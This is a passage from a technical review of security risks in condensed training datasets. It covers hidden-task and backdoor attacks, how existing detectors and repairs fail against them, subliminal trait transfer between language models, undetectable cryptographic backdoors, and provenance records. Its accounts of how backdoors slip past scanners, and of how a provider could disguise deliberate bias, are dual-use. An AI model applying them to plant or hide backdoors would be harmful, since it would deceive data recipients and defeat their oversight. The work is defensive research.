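2. Cut each new image into patches and keep the patches that a pretrained classifier finds most realistic.
3. Join four patches into one synthetic image and give it a soft label.
4. Adjust the result by trajectory matching, with the full collection of disguised images in place of the original dataset.

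The Transporter's loss balances the two requirements in step 1:

$$\lambda_v\,\|x_c - x_o\| + \lambda_s\,\|F(x_c) - F(x_h)\|$$

Here $x_o$ is the photograph, $x_h$ is the digit, $x_c$ is the disguised image, and $F$ is a pretrained network that extracts features. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_s$ set the relative importance of the disguise and the hidden content.

Shi and colleagues used 50 images per class and assumed that the recipient would fine-tune a pretrained model. On the hidden task, the downstream models were more than 96% accurate with ten classes and more than 64% accurate with 100. Their accuracy on the intended task was within 1.52 percentage points of that of a model trained on a clean condensed dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the intended task and digits as the hidden one, a ResNet-18 scored 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on the digits. Three types of network that the attacker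 had not used scored 63.9% to 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and at least 95.5% on the digits.

Chance can't explain these results, because a model that knew nothing about digits would agree with an arbitrary pairing only about a tenth of the time. Still, 98.8% is remarkably high for a model that learned digits from 500 disguised images, so an independent replication would be valuable. The attack also needs a large enough dataset. With 25 images per class, accuracy on the hidden ten-class tasks stayed above 84%, but accuracy on the intended task fell.

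Adding some real photographs to the training data does little to weaken the hidden skill. The skill declined only slightly when the proportion of real data was 50% or less, and dropped sharply above 70%. If that proportion is a share of the training mixture, a recipient with 500 synthetic images would need about 1,170 real ones to reach 70%. Many recipients want a condensed dataset because they don't have that many real images.

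Shi and colleagues also tried STRIP, a backdoor test that superimposes other images on an input and checks whether the model's output stays the same. It did not distinguish hidden-task inputs from ordinary ones, as expected, because there is no trigger to keep the output stable. Training with DP-SGD removed the hidden skill only when the noise was strong enough to ruin the model's ordinary accuracy too. An operator who looks at the queries may have a better chance of detecting the hidden task, because a stream of handwritten digits is out of place in a service that sorts photographs of animals and vehicles.

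### Groups that condensation loses or distorts

A condensed dataset can also mislead its recipient by what it leaves out. If the original has few examples of some group, the condensed version may represent that group badly or not at all, even if nobody intended this.

Cui, Wang and colleagues measured the problem with coloured digits in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024). They gave 95% of the examples of each digit the same colour, so that most zeros might be red, and coloured the remaining 5% at random. They then tested models on digits whose colours had nothing to do with their class. In ordinary training, the misleading colours lowered accuracy by about 4%. When the data was condensed to ten images per class, accuracy fell by more than 50% with each of the three methods they tried. Clothing pictures with misleading backgrounds gave similar results.

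Some of this comes from the small number of images. If a provider picks ten starting images at random for a class in which 95% have the usual colour, the chance that all ten have it is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The optimisation then amplifies the colour bias, since colour is easy for a network to learn and copying it into the condensed images can reduce the loss. But when Cui and colleagues linked classes to different kinds of blur and noise, the bias did less damage after condensation than in ordinary training. They suspect that blending many images cancels out the noise.

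A recipient can't easily repair the damage. A model trained on the biased digits, condensed by distribution matching to 50 images per class, was 23.8% accurate. An established correction method that the recipient could apply during training raised this to 53.7%. When the provider instead gave unusual records more weight during condensation, accuracy was 91.5%.

Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, explain why minority groups suffer. For a method that matches averages, the condensed images of a class settle near the average of all its records, and the largest group has the most influence on that average. Suppose 90% of the scans showing a disease come from one type of scanner and have a feature value of 2, while the other 10% come from another type and have a value of 12:

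$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 12 = 3$$

The target for the condensed scans is therefore 3, which is 1 away from the majority and 9 away from the minority. Moslemi and colleagues propose to correct this by giving each group equal weight. The target then moves to 7, which is 5 away from both.

Unfairness here is the largest gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on different groups within the same class. A gap of 100 means that, for at least one class, the model is always right about one group and always wrong about another. The table compares models trained on the original data with models trained on a condensed dataset of 50 images per class, made by distribution matching. In the coloured digits and the altered CIFAR-10, the groups differ by colour or by whether the images are in colour or grey. The other two datasets contain photographs of faces.

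| Dataset | Gap, original | Gap, condensed | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, condensed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10.06 | 100.00 | 97.69 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-10, partly grey | 48.96 | 73.22 | 69.71 | 45.3 |
| UTKFace | 43.60 | 53.50 | 83.30 | 72.3 |
| BFFHQ | 64.00 | 60.27 | 72.66 | 62.9 |

Moslemi and colleagues write that condensation amplifies any bias in the original, but their own results for BFFHQ don't support this. Across four methods and three sizes, 11 of the 12 ordinary condensed versions of BFFHQ had a smaller fairness gap than the original. However, a gap can also be small because the model performs equally badly for every group. The smallest gap, 7.12, came from a model that was 51.1% accurate at telling two age groups apart.

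The paper also states that smaller condensed datasets make the problem worse. But on the partly grey CIFAR-10, the gap was larger with 100 images per class than with 10 for all four methods. A recipient therefore can't assume that a larger condensed dataset will be fairer across groups.

Equal weighting worked well in most tests. It reduced the gap from 82.87 to 9.37 and raised accuracy from 45.4% to 62.4% on the partly grey CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class. *FairDD* (2024), an earlier method with the same aim, reduced the gap to 25.17 in that test. Both methods work during condensation and require each record's group label, so only someone with access to the original data can use them.

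These studies are about accidental bias. A provider who wanted to disadvantage a group could delete its records before condensation, or use the weights from Cui and colleagues in reverse so that rare records count for less. Neither would require a trigger or an unusual algorithm, and the result could look just like the accidental kind. An average test score might barely reveal it. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the test photographs, and the model classifies 90% of the others correctly but only 20% of that group:

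$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.865$$

The overall accuracy is only 3.5 points lower than it would be if the model did equally well for everyone, and a recipient would probably attribute that loss to condensation. A recipient who thinks to test each group separately, and has enough examples of the affected group, would find the gap but would not learn whether the provider caused it on purpose.

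### Traits that pass through model-written data

Research on language models suggests that training data can also pass on a trait without any visible trace of it. The data in this research is synthetic but not condensed, because a model writes it and nobody optimises it to stand in for an original dataset. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and extend these experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference for dolphins also passed through ordinary paraphrased text, almost as strongly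 when the text contradicted that preference. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process both images and text.

Subliminal learning is usually thought to require that teacher and student share a starting model, because Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes this, reporting transfer between small language models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found it in only one of four models when an instruction supplied the trait, and it failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights, but *Tracing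 Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found it without LoRA. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Condensed datasets with soft labels also train one network on another's output, so they might have a similar effect, but these experiments did not test them. A recipient who trains an image classifier from random weights would not meet the usual condition of a shared starting model.

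## What tests on the received data and the trained model can show

A recipient who suspects a backdoor can examine the condensed dataset, the model trained on it, and the inputs later submitted to that model. Researchers designed most of the available checks for ordinary training sets. Nearly all the published results on condensed sets come from attack papers, which try some of these checks to show that the attack survives them. Researchers who have just built an attack have little reason to keep adjusting a defence until it works, so the defence failures they report are less convincing than the successes.

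Most checks also need something that the provider did not supply:

| Check | Clean data | Clean model | Knowledge of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the condensed images | No | No | No |
| Measure clean test accuracy | Labelled test images | No, but an expected accuracy | No |
| Search each class for odd samples | Clean samples in the same class | No | No |
| Search the model for a trigger | Some images | No | No |
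| Reject inputs whose label is too stable | Some images | No | No |
| Smooth small patterns out of inputs | Images to train the filter | No | Only in one version |
| Prune suspicious neurons | A small labelled set | No | No |
| Retrain the model to imitate a clean one | A labelled set | Yes | No |
| Measure attack success rate | Test images | No | Yes |

The clean data has to come from somewhere other than the provider, who could have tampered with any real records it sent. A recipient may have a few hundred images of its own, but one with many thousands would have little need for the condensed dataset. The limitation in the last row affects all the other rows, because a recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether a filter or a repair has worked.

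### Looking at the images

Viewing all 100 images would catch the crudest tampering, such as a white square pasted into the same corner of several airplane images. It might also reveal wrong labels or near-copies of private photographs.

Attacks that work through condensation leave less obvious signs. Liu and colleagues printed condensed CIFAR-10 images with and without Doorping, and judged the trigger to be completely hidden. Yang and colleagues, arguing for InkDrop, claim that images from earlier attacks contain visible artefacts. These are the researchers' own impressions, and neither paper describes a test with independent viewers. Liu and colleagues could also compare the altered images with unaltered ones, whereas a recipient sees only one version, and odd textures are normal in condensed images.

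### Measuring accuracy

In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, clean test accuracy was 0.635 with Doorping and 0.649 without it, a difference of 0.014 that a recipient might not notice.

With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.649 \times 0.351}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0048$$

The difference is nearly three times the standard error, so the test set is big enough to detect it. With 500 test images, the standard error would be 0.021, and the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise.

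Training also adds variation. Accuracy across repeated runs on the same kind of condensed dataset had a standard deviation of about 0.01. For a single model, combining this with the sampling error from 10,000 labelled test images gives $\sqrt{0.0048^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.011$, so a shortfall of 0.014 would be unremarkable. Averaging the accuracies of ten models would reduce the combined figure to about 0.006, less than half the shortfall. A recipient who did this could probably notice the difference, provided they knew that an honest dataset would have given 0.649.

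Recipients don't know what accuracy to expect, and they can't find out by testing. It depends on the original data, the condensation method, the network and the training recipe. For the 2018 method with 100 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used different networks, and their results are 10.9 points apart. That gap is almost eight times as large as the one Doorping caused. A dishonest provider could also advertise an accuracy of 0.635, which would match the recipient's measurements.

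The backdoor doesn't always reduce accuracy. On SVHN with gradient matching and AlexNet, the backdoored models were slightly more accurate on average than the clean ones, but Liu and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.894).

A large shortfall in accuracy, like the worst ones from the *Dark Distillation* attack, is still worth investigating, although poor condensation can also cause one. Good accuracy does not show how the model responds to triggered inputs.

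### Searching each class for odd samples

In an ordinary poisoned training set, only a few samples in the target class carry a trigger and a false label. Several defences try to separate these from the genuine ones by passing every sample through a trained network and comparing the resulting features.

Spectral Signatures, one of these defences, finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and scores each sample by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

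$$\text{score}(x) = \big((f(x) - \bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the sample's feature vector, $\bar f$ is the class average and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. Poisoned samples should get high scores, but when Liu and colleagues tested the method on Doorping, the backdoored images had a lower average score than the clean ones in 11 of 16 settings.

SCAn tests whether one group or two better explain the features of a class, and it reports contamination when its test statistic exceeds 7.389. It missed the target class in every setting. The highest score for that class was 7.075, for Fashion-MNIST with gradient matching and ConvNet, and the others were all below 3.5.

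SPECTRE refines Spectral Signatures with a more robust estimate of how the features vary. For this test, Liu and colleagues put equal numbers of backdoored and clean condensed images in the target class and measured how accurately SPECTRE told them apart:

| Original dataset | 2018 method, AlexNet | Gradient matching, AlexNet | 2018 method, ConvNet | Gradient matching, ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
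| Fashion-MNIST | 60% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| STL10 | 20% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| SVHN | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% |

The average is 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. A few of the results are too good to be luck. Four of the 16 settings reached 80% or more, which guessing would do only about once in 90 attempts if there were ten images of each kind and SPECTRE marked ten as backdoored. The 20% for STL10 is just as unlikely by chance. SPECTRE may have separated the two groups there but swapped their labels, which could easily happen when neither group is a minority.

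Backdoored images sometimes differ measurably from clean ones, but a real recipient has no clean set to compare them with. The provider optimises all ten airplane images against the same mixture of ordinary and altered records, so each of them may carry part of the backdoor. A test that looks for a few odd samples among normal ones won't work if the whole class is affected.

Ten samples per class is also very little data for this kind of statistics. If each image has 100 features, the table of how they vary together (the covariance matrix) has

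$$\frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 5{,}050$$

separate entries, and the ten images supply only 1,000 numbers from which to estimate them. Real networks often have many more features than that. A larger condensed dataset makes the estimate better, but 50 images per class is still far from the thousands for which people designed these tests.

### Searching the model for a trigger

The recipient can instead search the downstream model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, takes some clean images and looks for the smallest change that would make the model assign all of them to one class. It repeats this for every class. If a model has a small white square as a trigger for "airplane", the change for that class should be unusually small. The method expresses this as an anomaly index:

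$$\frac{|s_c - m|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\,|s_j - m|}$$

where $s_c$ is the size of the change for class $c$ and $m$ is the median size over all the classes. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose making a well-trained model predict a given class takes changes of 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 62, 63, 65 and 68 pixels for nine classes, but only 4 pixels for airplanes. The median is 59, and the airplane class has an index of 9.3. Suppose a weaker model is easier to steer to any class, requiring changes of 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 16, 19, 22, 25 and 30 pixels. The median is then 15, and the same four-pixel trigger has an index of only 1.1.

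Something like the second case may explain the results for condensed data, since a model trained on 100 images is likely to be easy to fool in many ways. For Doorping, every index was below 2, even though its trigger is a single small patch of the kind Neural Cleanse should find. For SneakDoor, from Yang and colleagues, the indices ranged from 0.95 to 1.91 across three datasets and four condensation methods. Some of the Doorping indices were also around 1.9. Neither set of tests includes indices for clean condensed datasets, so we can't tell whether 1.9 is unusually high for such a model. A lower threshold might catch some of these backdoors or mainly produce false alarms.

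SneakDoor is also harder for Neural Cleanse to detect, because Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on images of every class, while SneakDoor fits a different change to each image of a single class. A recipient could search each pair of source and target classes separately, which means 90 searches for ten classes. But SneakDoor chooses a pair that models already confuse, such as cat and dog, so a suspiciously small change would also make a clean model classify a cat as a dog.

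Two other scanners did no better. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that push the model towards one label whatever the input is. It flagged no neurons in any Doorping model, even though Doorping builds its trigger around this sort of neuron. The triggers that ABS reconstructed worked on 14% to 57% of images for SneakDoor and 10% to 51% for InkDrop. Yang and colleagues call the SneakDoor rates uniformly low, but without figures for clean models it is hard to say whether 57% should have raised an alarm. PIXEL, a newer method of reconstructing triggers, gave scores below its threshold for both SneakDoor and InkDrop.

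*The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes a similar outcome for the two attacks by Chung and colleagues. Both evaded existing defences, and relax-trigger was the more robust across the eight defences they tried. The survey also covers BGC, a backdoor attack on condensed graphs (data about items and the links between them). BGC withstood several defences, so the problem doesn't seem to be confined to images.

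### What a large detection programme found

Much broader evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, teams built detectors for backdoored models, and independent evaluators tested the detectors on clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often can't see how a supplier trained them. It did not study condensed data, but a recipient could run the same detectors on a model trained on such data.

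Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had reference models to learn from. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, is much slower but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions. Both often needed substantial rework when the teams switched to a different kind of task, such as from images to text.

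A recipient's downstream model is usually small, which should help weight analysis, but suitable reference models are harder to get. Training 50 models on the same suspect dataset doesn't help, because all 50 may have the backdoor. The recipient could instead condense a public collection, train clean and deliberately backdoored models on the results, and use those models to train a detector. It isn't known whether that detector would recognise a backdoor from a different original dataset, and the programme's difficulties with new kinds of task suggest it might not.

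People may also fail to recognise a trigger after it has been reconstructed. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to reconstruct the triggers of 16 backdoors in an image classifier, and 100 people then tried to identify each reconstruction from eight options. A TrojAI team's entry came second. For a clownfish patch, 92% of people chose correctly. For an elephant-skin texture, only 5% did, which is worse than guessing, although that trigger worked every time on the model. The entrants knew about both backdoors in advance.

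The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A positive result is therefore hard to interpret, particularly for condensed data, because condensation can amplify misleading associations in the original. If a scanner finds a small pattern that makes the model label cats as dogs, the weakness is real, but the scan doesn't show that the provider planted it. The weakness's origin matters a great deal in deciding whether to accuse the provider, though perhaps not much in deciding whether to use the model.

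One TrojAI experiment shows how much easier detection becomes with the trigger in hand. The researchers took 40 language models with planted backdoors and recorded the models' internal values while they read clean and triggered text. Then they averaged the values for each group and used the difference as a detector:

$$w = \mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{inactive}}, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot h$$

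where $h$ is the set of internal values for a new text and a high score means the backdoor is probably active. They rated each detector by the chance that it scores a random active case above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the best layer of each model, the median rating was 0.993. It averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the unwanted response straight after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The backdoor clearly leaves a strong signal inside the model, but finding it this way requires examples of triggered text, which are exactly what a recipient lacks.

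Reese and colleagues add that a backdoor with a lower success rate may be harder to notice, because it can need fewer poisoned samples and the usual signs may be weaker. This may apply to SneakDoor's faintest triggers, which fail more often than its stronger ones.

### Filtering inputs while the model is in use

A recipient who can't find a backdoor may still be able to block the inputs that activate it, for example with STRIP, which superimposes other images on each input. A blend of a cat and a truck should make an ordinary model's prediction uncertain. If the cat image carries a strong trigger, though, a backdoored model may keep predicting "airplane" whatever the other image is.

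STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when the answers are confident:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\,\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of blends and $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for blend $n$. $H$ is 0 if the model gives a single class a probability of 1 for every blend, and 1 if it gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each time. The recipient calculates $H$ for some clean images to find the usual range, then rejects any input whose $H$ is well below it.

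STRIP was the most successful check against Doorping. With ten blends per image, it missed at most 11% of triggered images in 14 of the 16 settings, and usually fewer than 3%. It wrongly rejected no more than 2.3% of clean images. In the other two settings, both with gradient matching on Fashion-MNIST, it missed every triggered image. The recipient couldn't have predicted these failures, because measuring the miss rate requires the trigger.

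Liu and colleagues then looked for a way around STRIP. Some of the triggers that Doorping discards during condensation have a weaker effect on the model. With one of these, the attack success rate was 0.767 and STRIP accepted 59.5% of the triggered images. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share of images that both passed the filter and fooled the model would be

$$0.767 + 0.595 - 1 = 0.362$$

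An attacker who can try several times would be happy with 36%.

STRIP depends on a trigger that dominates the whole image. SneakDoor's changes are faint and specific to each photograph, so blending in another picture would probably destroy them, and the model's predictions would then vary as they do for clean inputs. This is only an expectation, because Yang and colleagues' main tests of SneakDoor and InkDrop did not include STRIP.

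A filter can also clean inputs instead of rejecting them. A de-noising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise from images, may also remove a small trigger. Liu and colleagues conclude that it reduces accuracy too much, but their own results are more favourable. For CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, the filter reduced attack success from 1.000 to 0.013 with AlexNet and to zero with ConvNet, while accuracy fell by only about two points. With the 2018 method and AlexNet, it also stopped the attack but cut accuracy from 0.635 to 0.264. In one STL10 setting, the backdoor remained fully effective.

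The rates of zero are a little odd, because a healthy model would still recognise some photographs that really show the target class. The filter still seems to deserve more attention than the paper gives it, because the recipient needs only clean images to train it. The two gradient-matching models were poor to begin with, at 36% and 31% accuracy, so it would be useful to know whether the filter works as well on more accurate models.

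Liu and colleagues also tried a version that learns to remove one specific trigger. This version requires the trigger's pattern and position, and it usually reduced accuracy even more. A recipient with that information could instead reject any image that contains the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor from the model

Neural Attention Distillation retrains a suspect model on clean data so that its internal responses resemble those of a clean "teacher" model. Liu and colleagues tested it with 5% of the clean original dataset, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 photographs, and a teacher trained on clean data. Every model treated this way assigned all images to a single class. That is a strange result after further training on clean photographs, and it may reflect unsuitable settings more than a backdoor that is hard to remove. The test is also unrealistic for most recipients, because someone who already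 has a clean model for the task could use it instead.

Yang and colleagues tried two newer methods. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) makes the model forget a small clean dataset and then relearn it, and uses the results to find and remove suspicious neurons. With Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), the recipient plants its own backdoor during training and afterwards adds its trigger to every input, so that this backdoor overrides the attacker's. The table gives clean test accuracy, followed by attack success rate.

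| Attack, dataset and condensation method | No defence | RNP | PDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakDoor, CIFAR-10, distribution matching | 0.626 / 0.989 | 0.233 / 0.549 | 0.139 / 0.138 |
| SneakDoor, CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 0.537 / 0.996 | 0.387 / 0.134 | 0.100 / 0.000 |
| SneakDoor, CIFAR-10, DAM | 0.591 / 0.979 | 0.575 / 0.985 | 0.066 / 0.030 |
| SneakDoor, STL10, distribution matching | 0.598 / 0.973 | 0.279 / 0.063 | 0.472 / 0.043 |
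| InkDrop, CIFAR-10, distribution matching | 0.622 / 0.997 | 0.290 / 0.993 | 0.072 / 0.133 |
| InkDrop, STL10, distribution matching | 0.581 / 1.000 | 0.464 / 1.000 | 0.094 / 0.100 |

RNP reduced SneakDoor's success rate below 0.2 in only four of 12 settings, and in those four, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points. Against InkDrop, it left the success rate above 0.99 in seven of 12 settings. PDB usually stopped both attacks but nearly always ruined the model. Its one good result was against SneakDoor on STL10 with distribution matching, where accuracy fell by 13 points and the backdoor almost disappeared.

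Some of the PDB results look like a mistake in how the defence was applied. An accuracy of 0.066 on CIFAR-10 is below the 0.1 that guessing would give, and with 10,000 test images the difference is about 11 standard errors. A model that had learned nothing wouldn't score so far below chance. PDB shifts the labels during training and shifts them back afterwards, so an error in either step could produce this result. 500 condensed images may also be too few for a model to learn both the task and a second backdoor. Either way, these results don't show that PDB can't work on condensed data.

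The recipient can see only accuracy, so a recipient who keeps whichever RNP repair best preserves it could easily choose one that does nothing to the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with DAM, RNP lowers accuracy by less than two points but leaves the backdoor untouched, while with gradient matching it removes most of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by 15 points.

The TrojAI programme reached a similar conclusion about models in general. Reese and colleagues write that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean. They also cite work by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors as evidence that defenders may be able to reduce the threat without perfect detection.

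*Dark Distillation* leaves defences made specifically for condensed data to future work. RDM-DC (2023), which the InkDrop paper cites, is a condensation method designed to resist poisoned records. It helps an honest provider deal with bad contributors, but the recipient can't apply it to a finished dataset.

### Certified defences and samples from a single source

Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of poisoned samples can't change the model's answer. Yang and colleagues recommend using them during condensation, but such a guarantee doesn't protect against a dishonest provider.

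Deep partition aggregation is a simple example. The recipient divides the training set into separate groups, trains one model on each group, and lets the models vote. Altering one sample can affect only one group and so can change only one vote. If the winning class has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, each changed vote closes the gap by at most 2, so the answer is safe from any $r$ altered samples as long as

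$$r < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A recipient can divide a condensed dataset of 500 images, 50 for each of ten classes, into 50 groups with one image per class, then train a model on each group and take the majority answer. If 40 models answer "cat" and ten answer "dog", altering up to 14 images cannot change the majority answer.

The guarantee is that the vote would be the same with and without the alterations, as long as there are 14 or fewer. But the provider made all 500 images, so $r$ can be as large as 500, and there is no unaltered version of the dataset for the guarantee to refer to. Even SneakDoor, which tampers with only one class, alters 50 images, one in each of the 50 groups. The recipient does learn that the vote is stable if someone else later changes a few images, but a hash from the provider would protect against that more simply, without dividing an already tiny dataset into groups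 of ten.

The guarantee makes more sense before condensation, when an honest provider collects records from many people. It is still demanding, because tolerating 500 altered photographs out of 50,000 would require the winning class to lead by more than 1,000 votes. That requires more than 1,000 groups, each with fewer than 50 photographs. The recipient would also have to trust that the provider did this.

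### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tests may fix some of these failures, but not all of them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a dishonest supplier can build a model with a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier takes an ordinary model and adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid signature, perhaps hidden in tiny variations of the pixels. If it does, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who only submits inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and the security of banking and software updates depends on such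 forgery being infeasible. But someone who inspected the model's internal structure might notice the extra part.

The second construction also goes undetected by a tester who can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the later weights are trained. The supplier chooses the supposedly random weights so that they contain a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random weights would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

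Neither proof covers a condensed dataset, because both constructions assume that the supplier decides what is in the finished model. A provider of 100 images lacks that control, since the recipient writes the training program and draws the starting weights. For the first construction to apply, ordinary training on those images would have to produce a working signature checker, and nothing in the proof suggests that it would. The second construction hides its pattern in the random weights, so the training data can be perfectly clean, and the construction fails if the recipient picks its own weights.

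A backdoor may be harder to hide in a dataset than in a model. Anyone who holds the condensed dataset can train models on it, so an efficient test that recognises a backdoor in those models also provides an efficient way to recognise it in the dataset. An undetectable dataset would therefore have to produce undetectable models and also show no sign of tampering itself. This doesn't rule out such a dataset, and practical tests have done badly even against attacks that don't use cryptography.

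The proofs apply directly if the provider also sends a trained network, as can happen with the methods for large image sets, and the recipient deploys it. The risk is smaller if the recipient uses the network only to label training images. With the first construction, the network gives ordinary images the same labels as an honest network would, so a model trained on those labels cannot learn the secret behaviour. However, the provider chooses the images and could include some with valid signatures. A model trained on a few of those might learn a cruder association, but it would be very unlikely to learn to check signatures.

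## What signatures, provenance records and proofs can establish

A provider who won't send the original data can offer documents or cryptography instead. These could support three claims: that the file is the one the provider sent, that a stated procedure produced it from one specific original, and that this original is genuine and unpoisoned. A signature supports the first claim with almost no effort. Supporting the second is possible, but the methods range from inconvenient to requiring enormous amounts of computation. Nothing described here establishes the third, and the best-hidden backdoors depend on a tampered original.

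### Confirming who sent the file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, called a hash. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash is 256 bits long whether the file is 0.3 MB of images or 100 GB of labels. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the provider reads out the hash of its file over the phone and the recipient computes the same hash from the download, the download is identical to the provider's file.

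The hash has to reach the recipient by a different route from the file, because someone who breaks into a hosting account could replace both. A digital signature makes this easier. The provider signs the file's hash with its secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, which the provider has published. An untrustworthy host then can't alter the file undetected, because the altered file would need a new signature. The recipient still has to obtain the right public key, and the provider has to keep the secret key safe.

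This is enough to stop the *Dark Distillation* attack, in which an outsider adds a backdoor to an honest provider's finished dataset. The check takes a fraction of a second for 100 small images.

A signature protects only the files it covers. A condensed dataset may come with soft labels, a teacher network, code for cropping and flipping the images, and a settings file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, note that developers often sign or hash model files but leave the accompanying templates and configuration files unprotected. In their experiments, tampering with the code and settings around language models altered their output even though the weights were unchanged. A recipient of signed images and unsigned labels would have a similar problem. The provider can avoid it by signing a list of every file's hash, along with the dataset's name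 and version number. Without a version number, an interceptor could deliver an older dataset whose signature is still valid.

A dishonest provider can sign a backdoored dataset, and an honest one may do so unknowingly if its systems have been compromised. In the SolarWinds breach, which Arif and colleagues mention as a supply-chain example, attackers got into the system that built the company's software updates, so the backdoored update that customers installed had a valid company signature.

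A signature can serve as evidence against a dishonest provider. If someone later finds a backdoor, the provider can't easily deny having sent that file, although it could claim that someone had stolen its key and signed the file. Publishing the file's hash also makes it riskier for the provider to give reviewers a clean copy and one customer a poisoned copy.

### What provenance records contain

A signature identifies the sender, but the recipient may also want to know where the data came from. There are several standard schemes for recording this.

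C2PA, a standard from a coalition of media and technology companies, attaches a signed record to a file, usually a photograph or video. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes machine-learning datasets in a form that software can read. SPDX and CycloneDX began as inventories of software components and now cover datasets too. The Data Provenance Standards, from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, define fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted use.

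| Scheme | What a provider can record about a condensed dataset | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA | The files that went into it and the actions that produced it | The signature, and whether the file has changed since signing |
| Croissant | Its files and structure, with free text on collection and processing | The hashes of the listed files |
| SPDX | The collection process, preprocessing, known biases and links to related datasets | The hashes and the format of the record |
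| CycloneDX | Its "pedigree", which lists ancestors and changes | The hashes, and the signature if there is one |
| Data Provenance Standards | The source, the method of generation and the location of records for contributing datasets | Whether the record is complete |

In all five schemes, the provider or someone acting for it writes the entry about the original data. Software can show that nobody has changed the entry since, but it doesn't compare the entry with the original.

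A dishonest provider may be able to hide an attack without putting anything false in the provenance record. Suppose a provider uses SneakDoor, which adds slightly altered cat photographs to the dog class before condensation. The provider's record could truthfully state that the dataset is synthetic, that it comes from a private photograph collection with a certain hash, and that the method was distribution matching with 50 images per class. An honest provider's record would look the same apart from the hash, and a recipient who has never seen the collection could not tell from the hash which provider was honest.

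Official guidance has a similar limit. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It recommends that organizations track the provenance of their data, use hashes to detect changes and use digital signatures to authenticate revisions. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromise. These are sensible precautions against outsiders and careless suppliers, but a supplier who planted a backdoor could falsely certify the data.

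*Position* (2026), a paper about the privacy claims of synthetic-data companies, reviewed the public documentation of commercial tools and found no external audit for Tonic.ai or Hazy. Tonic.ai's differential privacy setting is off by default, and Hazy measures privacy risk with internal metrics. The companies' claims may still be true, but without an external audit, customers have little evidence beyond the companies' word.

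Provenance records still help honest parties find mistakes, trace a dataset after a problem emerges and notice when a supplier changes its source. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one of several layers of defence, and consider it impractical for any single organization to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

### Committing to one original

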